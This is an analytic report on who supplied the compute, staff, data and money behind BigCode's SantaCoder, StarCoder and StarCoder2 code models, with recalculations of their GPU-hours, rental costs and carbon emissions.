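# Who paid for BigCode: compute, funding and institutional support behind its code models

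## What BigCode was and what its backers contributed besides computers

BigCode is a research collaboration that builds large language models for code and publishes both the models and their training data. A large language model learns patterns from a huge body of text and then generates new text. A model trained on code can finish a half-written function or write a new one from a description in plain English. ServiceNow and Hugging Face led the project. ServiceNow sells software that businesses use to run their internal workflows, and Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The two companies announced BigCode on 26 September 2022 and invited researchers from other institutions to join.

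*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea for BigCode to a conversation in Utrecht, where Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research approached Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. De Vries had in mind a project like BigScience, an earlier collaboration of hundreds of researchers that released the multilingual language model BLOOM in July 2022. The two companies signed a research collaboration agreement that covered preparing and releasing training data, training models, and creating a set of tests for coding ability that outside scientists would help to build.

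The founders first aimed for a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size). They wanted it to match Codex, a code model that OpenAI offered as an online service without releasing the model itself. By the time ServiceNow publicly announced the project in *BigCode*, the target had grown to 15 billion. Hughes and colleagues argue that because companies keep secret how they build code models, only a few well-funded laboratories can shape the technology.

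The project released three generations of models:

| Generation | Release date | Parameters | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder | 22 December 2022 | 1.1 billion | Python, Java and JavaScript code |
| StarCoderBase and StarCoder | 4 May 2023 | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion tokens; StarCoder had 35 billion more, all Python |
| StarCoder2 | 28 February 2024 | 3, 7 and 15 billion (three models) | 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens |

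The first two dates come from BigCode's *Milestones*, and the third comes from DevOps Digest's *ServiceNow, Hugging Face, and NVIDIA Release StarCoder2* (2024). The chip maker NVIDIA joined the two founding companies only for StarCoder2.

A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a model reads as one unit. Developers train models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A cluster is a group of servers, each with several GPUs, linked so they can work on one job. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 100 GPUs running for ten hours use 1,000 GPU-hours.

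Hughes and colleagues describe the resources the project used, reasoning that cost figures help people see how public and private institutions might take part in such work. They give dollar amounts for only two items: $39,000 for labelling personal data and about $6,000 for a meetup. For training they report GPU-hours, electricity and emissions, and for staff they report a headcount. Compute and salaries were almost certainly the largest costs, but neither is priced, so the published total of about $45,000 covers a small and unrepresentative part of the spending.

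### Collecting the code

ServiceNow's first large contribution, to gathering the training code, came before BigCode was announced. Most public code is on GitHub, a website where developers keep their projects in folders called repositories. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team copied them. The team first extracted 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive, an open-source project that records public activity on GitHub, using its records for January 2015 to March 2022. A cluster of computers then spent a couple of months copying the repositories and succeeded for 137.36 million of them, or 62%; some owners had deleted their repositories or made them private. All the downloads took place between November 2021 and June 2022, so the crawl ended about three months before the announcement.

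The copies contained 51.76 billion files, but only about one in ten (5.28 billion) were distinct. The team kept one copy of each, left out binary files and most files above one megabyte, and still had 92.36 terabytes to store. GH Archive listed a licence for 26.4 million repositories, and the team ran licence-detection software on the other 110.9 million. They kept only code under permissive licences, which let others copy and change it with few conditions. The resulting dataset, The Stack, was released on 27 October 2022 and held 3.1 terabytes in 30 programming languages. Its size is a poor guide to the work involved, since it was only about 3% of what ServiceNow had stored.

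Hughes and colleagues credit this effort to ServiceNow and give its size as 5.28 billion files and 92 terabytes. Elsewhere they put the source dataset at 102 terabytes, without explaining the difference. The two figures may differ only in units, since 92.36 terabytes in binary units equals 101.6 in decimal units. They do not give the cost of the crawl or the storage. They note that only the project's stewards can use the raw collection, while anyone who accepts the terms of use can download the filtered part.

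Other people helped expand the dataset at no charge to the two companies. Legal-technology specialists helped identify 193 types of permissive licence, and the project used their list to enlarge The Stack to 6.4 terabytes in December 2022. Hugging Face hosts the dataset and pays the running cost of serving it to users, who had downloaded it 50,200 times by 3 May 2023.

For StarCoder2, BigCode no longer relied on ServiceNow's crawl. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Name of the Stack v2*, built the new dataset from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects and preserves the world's source code. Software Heritage had gathered this code for its own purposes, and BigCode obtained it under licence. The raw dataset came to 67.5 terabytes. Hugging Face's own code research team produced a third version in 2026 by crawling GitHub directly. According to *Fresh Data for Coding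 Models*, the team credits BigCode with the groundwork.

### Staff and volunteers

Both companies assigned researchers, engineers, lawyers and specialists in ethics and governance to the project. Hughes and colleagues estimate that these staff contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees for the duration of the project, but do not give the dates of that period. If it ran from the announcement to the release of StarCoder, a little over seven months, the total is about 3.7 person-years. If it ran to December 2023, when they published the Governance Card, the total is about seven. ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product*, a company account from 2024, repeats the figure of six "since the project began", which covers a still longer period. The company may have reused the earlier estimate.

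At an assumed cost to the employer of $150,000 per person-year, which is probably low for AI researchers, even the shorter period would come to around $550,000, twelve times the cost of the labelling and the meetup combined. It is also unclear whether the six include the ServiceNow staff who ran the crawl before the launch.

Volunteers' time is harder to count, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They say only that volunteers gave at least as much time as the companies' employees did, and they show no calculation. Six full-time posts make about 240 hours a week, and the project had more than 600 members by May 2023, so 24 minutes a week from each would have been enough to match that. A few people surely did far more, and many did nothing.

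The volunteers' recorded work includes labelling and inspecting data. For SantaCoder, community members marked personal information in 400 samples of code. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes how eighteen volunteers inspected data for that model by eye, covering 300 file types. The organisers asked each to go through 50 to 100 files and confirm that they looked like ordinary code written by people, rather than raw data or machine output. The project dropped 36 of the file types as a result. For StarCoder2, fifteen community members checked about 1,000 file types in the same way, and the project dropped 130.

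ServiceNow and Hugging Face did not pay BigCode's volunteers, but someone else usually did. The project asked for people with a professional research background and generally expected them to belong to a university or a company laboratory. The StarCoder paper lists employees of IBM Research, SAP and Telefónica, as well as academics from more than a dozen universities. Other employers therefore contributed some of the volunteer time, knowingly or not, and nobody has estimated how much. Early on, the contributors were mostly the two hosts' own employees. The first paper on The Stack lists thirteen people, of whom eleven worked for ServiceNow or Hugging Face and two were independent researchers.

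### Paying people to label personal data

Public code contains many details that programmers did not mean to publish, such as passwords, access keys and email addresses, and a model trained on it may repeat them. BigCode wanted to find and mask these details before training StarCoder. Existing commercial tools did not work well enough, so the project decided to build its own detector, which required examples labeled by hand.

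Hugging Face paid for the marking through Toloka, which distributes small online tasks to a large pool of workers. Li and colleagues report that 1,399 people in 35 countries worked through 12,000 files of about 50 lines each and marked 22,950 pieces of personal or secret information. The organisers had considered services with salaried staff, but chose Toloka because most of the other providers they reviewed would not give enough information or guarantees about their workers' pay. Speed also mattered because work on the rest of the project was waiting for the labels.

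According to Hughes and colleagues, the hourly wage had to exceed the US federal minimum of $7.25 and buy as much in the worker's own country as $16.50, the highest state minimum wage, bought in the United States. The organisers set the rate at $7.30 and opened the work only to countries where, by purchasing power parity, that was worth at least as much as $16.50 in the United States. A country therefore qualified if its prices were no more than about 44% of the American level (7.30 / 16.50).

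Li and colleagues report that workers averaged 206 tasks in 3.1 hours and earned about $27 each, or roughly $8.70 an hour, somewhat above the target rate. For 1,399 workers, that comes to about $37,800, close to the $39,000 that Hugging Face reported paying. The same hours at $16.50 an hour would have cost about $72,000. The rule protected workers by the standard of local prices, and it also saved Hugging Face a good deal of money by confining the job to cheaper countries.

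In a follow-up survey, Toloka asked workers whether they would like to join another project like this one, and their answers averaged 4.92 out of 5. Only 519 of the 1,399 workers completed the survey, and those who disliked the work had less reason to do so. A check of 300 files found that the workers had caught 99% of email addresses but only 53% of secret identifiers, and the project gave up on training its detector to find secret identifiers.

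All of the $39,000 went to the workers. Toloka waived its platform fees and gave free advice because this was a research project. The waived fees are a corporate donation of unknown size. The StarCoder paper lists two Toloka employees as co-authors.

### The meetup, public grants and university computers

ServiceNow Research spent about $6,000 on a venue and hospitality for a gathering in New Orleans on 2 December 2022, timed to coincide with NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. More than 75 members came. Hugging Face supplied stickers and T-shirts, and later sent shirts to the research paper's named contributors. A week after the gathering, a community member held a similar meetup at a conference in Abu Dhabi.

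Public money reached BigCode indirectly, through the academics who took part. Li and colleagues acknowledge two awards from the US National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American university science. These supported three authors at Northeastern University and one at Wellesley College. Lozhkov and colleagues acknowledge three awards from the foundation, including one of the earlier two. These partly supported two of the same four authors and three researchers at the University of Illinois. A fellowship from the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities supported another author of both papers, and the games company Roblox partly sponsored one author of the second.

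These grants supported particular researchers, some only in part, so they did not fund BigCode in the same sense as Hugging Face's payment to Toloka. The acknowledgements do not specify how much of the money or time went into the models. American taxpayers did, however, pay for some of the labour to which the estimate of volunteer hours assigns no monetary value.

Universities also lent machines for evaluating StarCoder2, which meant giving the finished model a long series of programming problems and checking its answers. Lozhkov and colleagues acknowledge computers provided by Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin and by Northeastern's research computing service, as well as Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Comparing many models on many tests, as their paper does, takes substantial computing power, but far less than training,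 which ran on clusters supplied by the companies.

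## SantaCoder and StarCoder: the hardware, who supplied it and the energy used

ServiceNow supplied the computers that trained SantaCoder, and Hugging Face supplied those that trained StarCoder. By BigCode's figures, training StarCoder took about 22 times as many GPU-hours as the final SantaCoder run and caused over 100 times the emissions. The project published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate most of these figures, and a few need correcting.

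### SantaCoder on ServiceNow's cluster

Hughes and colleagues report that the team trained SantaCoder on 96 V100 GPUs in ServiceNow's cluster, and they base their estimate of its emissions on electricity in Montreal. The V100, made by NVIDIA, was five years old at the time.

The published GPU-hours cover only the last of eight training runs. As Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, explain, the team first trained seven trial models on 118 billion tokens each, to settle design questions before attempting anything larger. One was a baseline. Two more each changed one feature of the baseline's design:

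- One dropped "fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to complete a gap inside a piece of code as well as to continue from its end.
- One replaced multi-query attention, a design that saves memory and speeds up the generation of text, with the more usual multi-head attention.

The other four kept the baseline's design but filtered its training data in different ways. One filter kept only code from repositories with at least five GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Another removed files with very few or very many comments, a third removed near-duplicate files more strictly, and the last removed files with unusually many tokens for their length.

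The star filter lowered scores on coding tests by 3 to 6% in all three programming languages. Stricter removal of near-duplicates raised scores slightly, as did the comment filter on most tests. The final model used both and trained for twice as long, on 236 billion tokens. It also kept fill-in-the-middle and multi-query attention, because the team judged the extra abilities and speed worth the small loss of accuracy. StarCoder later used the same architecture and method of removing duplicates, so ServiceNow's trial runs benefited that model too.

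Each trial took 3.1 days on the 96 GPUs, or 7,142 GPU-hours (3.1 × 24 × 96). Doubling that for the final model gives 14,285, one more than the 14,284 that Hughes and colleagues report. They therefore probably used the rounded 3.1 days rather than the cluster's logs, but the rounding could change the total by less than 2%.

Ben Allal and colleagues thank Hugging Face and ServiceNow for computing resources. Since the training ran on ServiceNow's cluster, Hugging Face's machines were presumably used for other work, such as preparing data or testing the models. Neither paper describes how they were used.

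### SantaCoder's electricity and emissions

BigCode estimated the emissions of its training runs in two steps:

*GPU-hours × average power per GPU = electricity*

*electricity × PUE × carbon intensity = emissions*

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20%. Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gases, in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity in a given place.

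For SantaCoder, Hughes and colleagues assume an average draw of 300 watts, which over 14,284 GPU-hours comes to 4,285 kWh. They put Montreal's carbon intensity at 0.029 kg per kWh, which is very low because Quebec generates nearly all its electricity from hydropower. They state a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 and report emissions of 124 kg.

That result leaves out the PUE. Multiplying electricity by carbon intensity (4,285 × 0.029) gives 124 kg, and the extra 20% raises it to 149 kg. The omission is probably a slip, since the StarCoder calculation in the same document includes the factor. The edit history of BigCode's *governance-card* (2023), the online version of the document, has an entry for 9 May 2023 labelled "polish, Santacoder emissions calculation", so the team was still working on the figure more than four months after it released the model. The paper of December 2023 still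 omits the factor. The difference of 25 kg is small, roughly what a petrol car emits in 100 to 150 kilometres.

Leaving out the trial runs makes a much bigger difference. Seven runs of 7,142 GPU-hours each total about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 3.5 times the final run. At the same power, PUE and carbon intensity, they would have used 15,000 kWh and emitted about 520 kg. That brings the whole SantaCoder effort to roughly 64,000 GPU-hours and 670 kg, more than five times the published emissions. This probably still undercounts the GPU time, since it assumes that every run worked the first time.

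The power figure may be too high. Hughes and colleagues give 300 watts as an average but do not explain how they obtained it. The V100 model common in large servers has a thermal design power (the manufacturer's rated maximum draw) of 300 watts, and chips usually average somewhat less than their maximum.

### A change of supplier for StarCoder

The companies originally intended to train the large model on ServiceNow's machines as well, and ServiceNow promised in its 2022 announcement to use its "in-house GPU cluster". But the team trained StarCoder on a Hugging Face cluster of 512 A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, in 64 servers. In the StarCoder paper, Li and colleagues thank only Hugging Face for the computing resources.

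StarCoder was not trained on ServiceNow's cluster, although that was the plan in September 2022. This is easy to miss because most descriptions of BigCode credit ServiceNow and Hugging Face together. On the day of the release, SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow and Hugging Face release open-source AI model for generating code* (2023) presented StarCoder as the product of a joint project, with contributions from both companies' engineers. Hughes and colleagues write that both companies made their clusters available for training BigCode models, which is true of the project as a whole.

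BigCode has not given a reason for the switch. Hughes and colleagues record the plan in their timeline and the outcome in their list of resources, but do not connect the two. ServiceNow's 2024 account of the project does not mention the switch.

A shortage of suitable chips at ServiceNow is a plausible explanation, but it is a guess. Ben Allal and colleagues put each SantaCoder trial run at 1.05 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, so the final run took about 2.1 × 10²¹. StarCoder's model card, the page that accompanies the download, gives 8.46 × 10²², which is 40 times as many. The final SantaCoder run took 6.2 days on 96 V100s, so StarCoder would have taken about 250 days on the same chips at the same rate. BigCode's whole second development cycle ran from January to April 2023. ServiceNow may well have had more than 96 GPUs, and with 512 V100s the job would have taken around 47 days. That would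 have been possible but tight, and it would have tied up a cluster that ServiceNow's other researchers presumably wanted to use. The V100 also lacks hardware support for the number format that the team chose for StarCoder.

It is also unclear who owned the new Hugging Face cluster. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), part of a university index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, lists Hugging Face as the hardware's owner, citing the Governance Card. Yet the StarCoder paper calculates emissions for us-west-2, a group of Oregon data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the Stanford entry also refers to Hugging Face's "AWS datacenters". Amazon normally owns the machines in its data centres and rents them out, so Hugging Face more likely rented the hardware than owned it. Hughes and colleagues do not give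 the terms. If Amazon offered a research discount or free credits, it also helped pay for StarCoder, but BigCode's papers do not credit it.

### How 512 GPUs shared the work

Training a model with 15.5 billion parameters takes far more memory than one GPU has. The usual methods take about 16 bytes per parameter to store the model and the running quantities that guide its updates. That comes to about 250 gigabytes, three times the memory of an A100, not counting the data. Li and colleagues therefore divided the work among GPUs in three ways at once.

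The team first split each layer of the model across four GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU did a quarter of the layer's multiplications, and the four then exchanged their partial results. The team also used pipeline parallelism, which divided the 40 layers into four consecutive stages, each on its own set of four GPUs, and passed text through the stages in order. Together the two methods spread one copy of the model over 16 GPUs, or two servers.

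The 512 GPUs held 32 such copies, which were trained using a method called data parallelism. Each copy processed different text. After every step, the GPUs combined the updates from all the copies and applied the same change to each one's parameters, so the copies stayed identical.

In each step, the 32 copies each processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, one after another. A step therefore covered 512 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, and the trillion tokens of training data took 250,000 steps.

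The team gave each copy of the model 16 sequences to reduce the time its GPUs sat idle. The last stage has nothing to do until the first sequence reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the others finish. With four stages and a single sequence, each GPU would be idle three quarters of the time. With 16 sequences, the standard schedule cuts this to 3/19, or about 16%. Hugging Face was paying for the idle time too, so reducing it meant more training for the same money.

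Li and colleagues stored numbers in a format called BF16 to avoid the instabilities that can ruin a long run, even though it ran 10% slower in their setup than the alternative, FP16. At that rate, the choice added around 32,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the final SantaCoder run used. They report a few restarts and no significant instability during training. Raymond Li (2023), the paper's first author, called it "smooth sailing" in slides for a talk that August.

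### StarCoder's electricity and emissions

Li and colleagues calculate the emissions of StarCoderBase, which is StarCoder before its extra Python training, with the same formula as for SantaCoder, but this time they apply the PUE. The table compares the published figures for both models with a recalculation.

| | SantaCoder, final run | StarCoderBase | StarCoder's Python stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
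| GPU-hours | 14,284 | 320,256 | 11,208 |
| Average power per GPU | 300 W | 280 W | 280 W (assumed) |
| Electricity before overheads | 4,285 kWh | 89,672 kWh | 3,138 kWh (calculated) |
| Carbon intensity per kWh | 0.029 kg | 0.15495 kg | 0.15495 kg (assumed) |
| PUE | 1.2 (stated but not applied) | 1.2 | 1.2 (assumed) |
| Published emissions | 124 kg | 16.68 tonnes | 0.58 tonnes |
| Recalculated emissions | 149 kg | 16.67 tonnes | 0.58 tonnes |

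For StarCoderBase, the overheads raise the electricity from 89,672 to 107,606 kWh. At 0.15495 kg of emissions per kWh, that gives 16.67 tonnes, which differs from the published 16.68 only by rounding. The figure of 280 watts per chip looks more like a real average than SantaCoder's 300, since the server version of this A100 has a rated maximum of 400. Li and colleagues do not say whether they measured the 280 watts. If the chips had drawn the full 400 watts throughout, emissions would have been about 24 tonnes.

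The figures for the Python stage seem to have been calculated from its share of the training tokens. The stage used 35 billion tokens, or 3.5% of a trillion, and Li and colleagues add 3.5% to the training time and emissions. The 11,208 GPU-hours on the model card are also 3.5% of 320,256, rounded down. This is a sensible way to estimate the resources used by a short extra stage on the same machines, but it is not an independent measurement.

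BigCode's figures for the length of the main run do not agree. Dividing 320,256 GPU-hours by 512 GPUs gives 625.5 hours, or just over 26 days, and the Python stage would have added almost another day. But the model card lists a training time of 24 days beside the GPU-hours, and Li's slides also give 24 days. The GPU-hours may include time lost to restarts that the 24 days leave out, but BigCode does not explain the difference. If 24 days is correct, StarCoderBase's emissions would be about 15.4 tonnes, 8% below the published figure.

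Stanford CRFM's index wrongly lists the time needed to build StarCoder as 11,208 hours, and gave BigCode a point for disclosing it. That figure is the GPU-hours used in the Python stage, which lasted about 22 hours on 512 GPUs. As elapsed time, 11,208 hours would be 467 days, more than twice the period between the project's announcement and the model's release.

StarCoder's emissions figure excludes some smaller jobs. The team built its personal-data detector on a separate model, StarEncoder, which took about two days to train on 64 A100s, or 3,072 GPU-hours. Running the detector over 815 gigabytes of code and text took another 800 GPU-hours. Together, these jobs add 1.2% to the GPU-hours of the main run, or around 200 kg of emissions if the team did the work in the same place. Li and colleagues do not report trial runs for StarCoder like the seven for SantaCoder, so the emissions from any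 such runs may be higher or lower than this.

Location affected emissions more than any of these corrections. By BigCode's figures, a kilowatt-hour in Oregon caused more than five times the emissions of one in Montreal. Training on the same A100s in Montreal would have emitted about 3.1 tonnes. At the rate they achieved on SantaCoder, ServiceNow's V100s would have needed roughly 575,000 GPU-hours and 173,000 kWh to train StarCoderBase, nearly twice the electricity that Hugging Face's cluster used. Even so, they would have emitted only about six tonnes, so on these rough numbers the change of supplier nearly tripled emissions.

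### What the computing would have cost to rent

BigCode never published a price for this computing time, so these costs are estimates. The two StarCoder stages together took 331,464 GPU-hours. They would have cost about $1.7 million at $5 an hour for each A100, a plausible on-demand price, or about $660,000 at $2, which assumes a large discount for a long contract. Hugging Face may have paid less than either figure if Amazon supported the project. It may also have paid more, because companies often have to reserve a cluster of this size for months and pay for it even when it is idle.

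Even the lower figure is about fifteen times the roughly $45,000 BigCode reported spending on data labelling and its meetup. At ten cents per kWh, electricity for the main run, including cooling, comes to around $11,000, so nearly all of the rent would have paid for the chips and the buildings, networks and staff that keep them running.

ServiceNow trained SantaCoder on its own cluster and paid no rent, but the same method gives a rough value for its contribution. At an assumed $1 to $3 an hour for each of the older V100 GPUs, the eight SantaCoder runs would have cost between $64,000 and $193,000. Hugging Face's computing for StarCoder was therefore worth roughly nine or ten times as much as ServiceNow's for SantaCoder, although the original plan was to train the large model on ServiceNow's cluster.

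## StarCoder2: NVIDIA joins and three companies each train a model

For StarCoder2, ServiceNow and Hugging Face brought in NVIDIA, which had made the chips for their earlier training runs. ServiceNow trained the 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face the 7-billion model and NVIDIA the 15-billion model. The three companies announced this division of work in a joint release on 28 February 2024 (ServiceNow, 2024).

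The three companies worked under the StarCoder2 Research Collaboration Agreement. Lozhkov and colleagues thank Jenny Hui of ServiceNow for leading its execution and write that it made training all three models possible. They do not describe its terms, so it is unclear whether any company paid another for computing time.

### How the computing divided

| | StarCoder2-3B | StarCoder2-7B | StarCoder2-15B |
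| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained by | ServiceNow | Hugging Face | NVIDIA |
| GPUs | 160 A100 | 432 H100 | 1,024 H100 |
| Training software | Fast-LLM | nanotron | NeMo |
| Tokens, including the long-context stage | 3.3 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| Arithmetic operations | 5.94 × 10²² | 1.55 × 10²³ | 3.87 × 10²³ |
| Share of operations | 10% | 26% | 64% |

The GPU counts come from BigCode's three model cards: *StarCoder2* for the 3B model, *starcoder2-7b* and *starcoder2-15b*. The H100 is the successor to the A100. Each company used its own software to divide the training among its GPUs.

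Lozhkov and colleagues estimated the operations using the common rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For NVIDIA's model, that gives 6 × 15 billion × 4.3 trillion, or 3.87 × 10²³ operations. The token counts include a final stage of 200 billion tokens that trained each model to handle longer passages, of up to 16,384 tokens.

Training the three models took about 6.0 × 10²³ operations in total, seven times as many as StarCoder. NVIDIA's model alone took 4.6 times as many as StarCoder. To train all three without NVIDIA, the two founders would have needed nearly three times the computation they used for the smaller two.

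NVIDIA trained its model on Eos, a supercomputer built from its own DGX H100 servers. NVIDIA's *StarCoder2-15B*, its catalogue page for the model, credits ServiceNow and Hugging Face with preparing the data. Because of a bug in reading the configuration, a setting that helps a model keep track of the order of tokens had a different value in the 15B model than in the two smaller ones. The team also stopped training after 1 million of the 1.1 million scheduled steps, and Lozhkov and colleagues do not explain why.

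NVIDIA may have run the machines for the 3B model too. Lozhkov and colleagues describe that model's computers as "provided by ServiceNow", but ServiceNow writes in *StarCoder 2*, a page on the website for its training software, that it trained the model on "NVIDIA's DGX SuperCloud". ServiceNow probably meant DGX Cloud, a hosted service that NVIDIA sells. Both descriptions could be correct if ServiceNow rented the machines or received time on them under the agreement. If so, about 74% of the computation for StarCoder2, all but Hugging Face's share, ran on computers that NVIDIA operated. ServiceNow does not say what it paid, if anything.

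In the same account, ServiceNow credits Fast-LLM with cutting training time by 20% compared with other software it does not name. If that is right, the saving was about 24,000 GPU-hours, more than the final SantaCoder run used. ServiceNow also reports that each GPU sustained 10,000 tokens per second. The published GPU-hours imply an average of about 8,900, but interruptions and time spent saving the model could easily explain the difference. The software seems to have been efficient: each A100 did about 2.2 times as many operations per hour as in the StarCoder run. Part of that gain probably came from the smaller model, which needs less traffic between GPUs.

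At the A100 rental prices assumed earlier ($2 to $5 an hour), the 3B model would have cost between $210,000 and $520,000 to train. H100s plausibly rented for $3 to $6 an hour at the time. At those prices, Hugging Face's model would have cost $460,000 to $920,000, and NVIDIA's $1.1 million to $2.3 million if its GPUs did as much work per hour as Hugging Face's. NVIDIA surely spent less than that, because it makes the chips and did not have to pay the market price for them.

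### What Software Heritage supplied

The fourth large contribution was the code, which Software Heritage licensed to the project from its archive. Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, hosts the archive, so French public money had helped pay for the collection. In ServiceNow's release, the archive's director, Roberto Di Cosmo, called StarCoder2 the first code-generating AI model to use the archive.

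Software Heritage also supplied a permanent identifier for every file, calculated from the file's contents. BigCode published the identifiers for its training data, so anyone can check exactly which files went into the models. The archive published its conditions for machine-learning use on 19 October 2023, about four months before the release. BigCode has not given a price for the licence or for the three-company agreement.

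The archive's code made up most of the training data, and BigCode added other material, such as GitHub discussions, documentation and Wikipedia. The 15B model's dataset contained 913 billion distinct tokens, about four times as many as StarCoder's, and NVIDIA trained the model on it for roughly four and a half passes.

### Emissions of the 3B and 7B models

For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues multiplied GPU-hours by each chip's thermal design power (TDP), its rated maximum draw, and then by the carbon intensity of the electricity:

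- 3B: 97,120 GPU-hours × 400 W = 38,848 kWh; at 0.386 kg per kWh, 15.0 tonnes
- 7B: 145,152 GPU-hours × 660 W = 95,800 kWh; at 0.2925 kg per kWh, 28.0 tonnes

The long-context stage brings the totals to 16.1 and 29.6 tonnes. All of these figures can be reproduced. The 7B model's GPU-hours equal exactly 14 days on 432 GPUs, so someone probably multiplied a rounded duration by the number of GPUs. The 3B model's GPU-hours equal 607 hours, or just over 25 days, on 160 GPUs, which looks more like a logged figure.

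Lozhkov and colleagues write that they estimated emissions from the long-context stage using its share of the tokens. For the 7B model, 200 billion out of 3.5 trillion tokens gives the published 1.6 tonnes. For the 3B model, the same method gives 0.97 tonnes, but they report 1.11. The higher figure corresponds to exactly 45 hours on 160 GPUs, so ServiceNow probably supplied the actual running time for that stage.

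BigCode also uses a slightly odd power rating for the H100, 660 watts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) gives the chip's maximum as 700 watts. Using 700 would raise the estimate for the 7B model's main run from 28.0 to 29.7 tonnes.

### The missing figure for NVIDIA's model

It seems that nobody has published an emissions estimate for the largest model, which has 15B parameters. Lozhkov and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that they would soon add one, but BigCode's model card still had none in July 2026, and NVIDIA gives none on its page for the model.

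The main run of the 15B model took about 2.5 times as many operations as that of the 7B, on the same type of chip. If efficiency, power and carbon intensity were also the same, the 15B run would have used around 365,000 GPU-hours, or 15 days on 1,024 GPUs, and emitted about 70 tonnes. The long-context stage would bring that to 74 tonnes. On this rough estimate, StarCoder2 as a whole emitted about 120 tonnes, and the published figures cover less than 40% of that.

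The weakest assumption is the carbon intensity, since neither BigCode nor NVIDIA gives the location of Eos on the model's pages. The main run would have emitted 37 tonnes at the carbon intensity BigCode used for StarCoder in Oregon, or 93 tonnes at ServiceNow's figure for the 3B model. Outsiders' estimates can be far off here. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about where the model was trained and how the electricity was generated.

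### Two ways of counting

BigCode estimated carbon emissions differently for StarCoderBase and StarCoder2, so the published figures are not directly comparable. For StarCoderBase, Li and colleagues used average power and added 20% for cooling and other overheads. The StarCoder2 calculation uses thermal design power (TDP) and adds nothing for overheads. The table gives emissions in tonnes for each model's main run under both methods, then recalculates all three as if they had run on Oregon's electricity.

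| | StarCoder method | StarCoder2 method | StarCoder2 method, Oregon electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoderBase | 16.7 (published) | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 12.6 | 15.0 (published) | 6.0 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 30.6 | 28.0 (published) | 14.8 |

The first column assumes average power draws of 280 watts for the 3B model's A100s, as in the StarCoder run, and 600 watts for the 7B model's H100s. The 600-watt figure is based on measurements by Morrison and colleagues, whose H100s drew just over 600 watts during training and about 100 while saving a copy of the model.

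Thermal design power (TDP) is meant as a ceiling, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, assumes that chips draw 60 to 80% of it. For A100s at 280 watts, the StarCoder2 method overstates the result by 19%, because the gap between average and maximum power is larger than the overheads it leaves out. For H100s running close to their maximum, the method probably understates the result slightly. Both errors are modest, but no single correction would fix them because they go in opposite directions.

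Location made a bigger difference. The 3B model used 43% as much electricity as StarCoderBase before overheads, but its published emissions are 90% as high, mainly because ServiceNow's electricity was two and a half times as carbon-intensive. With the same method and the same electricity, the 3B model's emissions would be 30% of StarCoderBase's. Lozhkov and colleagues do not name the location behind the 0.386 kg figure. It is close to the US average at the time, so they may have used a national figure because they did not know which data centre the cloud service had assigned.

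### What the published figures leave out

BigCode still disclosed far more than most developers do. Hugging Face added an emissions field to its model pages in 2022, but *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of repositories fill it in. The paper estimates that training the site's 5,227 most popular models emitted about 60,000 tonnes (±24,000). The average of around 11 tonnes per model is somewhat less than training StarCoderBase emitted.

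Both of BigCode's methods count only GPU electricity, with or without building overheads. Servers also contain processors, memory, fans and network equipment. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to include these, then by 1.2 for the building. For the 7B model at 600 watts per GPU, that gives about 53 tonnes, nearly double the published figure. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, takes its multipliers from the same source, the research group Epoch AI. It finds that GPU boards account for only about 40% of a facility's power in the less efficient data centres typical of Europe.

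Making the chips also causes emissions, though these are hard to estimate. Morrison and colleagues (2025) assumed 463 kg of CO2 equivalent per GPU, a figure taken from earlier work on BLOOM. Spread over four years of use, that is 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. At that rate, manufacturing would add about 4 tonnes to StarCoderBase's emissions and 3 tonnes to those of the two smaller StarCoder2 models combined. It would add 190 kg to SantaCoder's, more than the electricity for the final run produced, because Montreal's power is so clean. NVIDIA has since published a partial figure. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses it to estimate 164 kg for an H100, about a third of the older assumption.

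Machines also use power while idle. The first detailed accounting of this for a large open model covered BLOOM, which came from the collaboration that had inspired BigCode. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, training caused about 81 tonnes of emissions: 25 from the electricity used in training, 45 from the equipment and cluster while idle, and 11 from manufacturing. BigCode's method would have counted only the 25 tonnes from training electricity.

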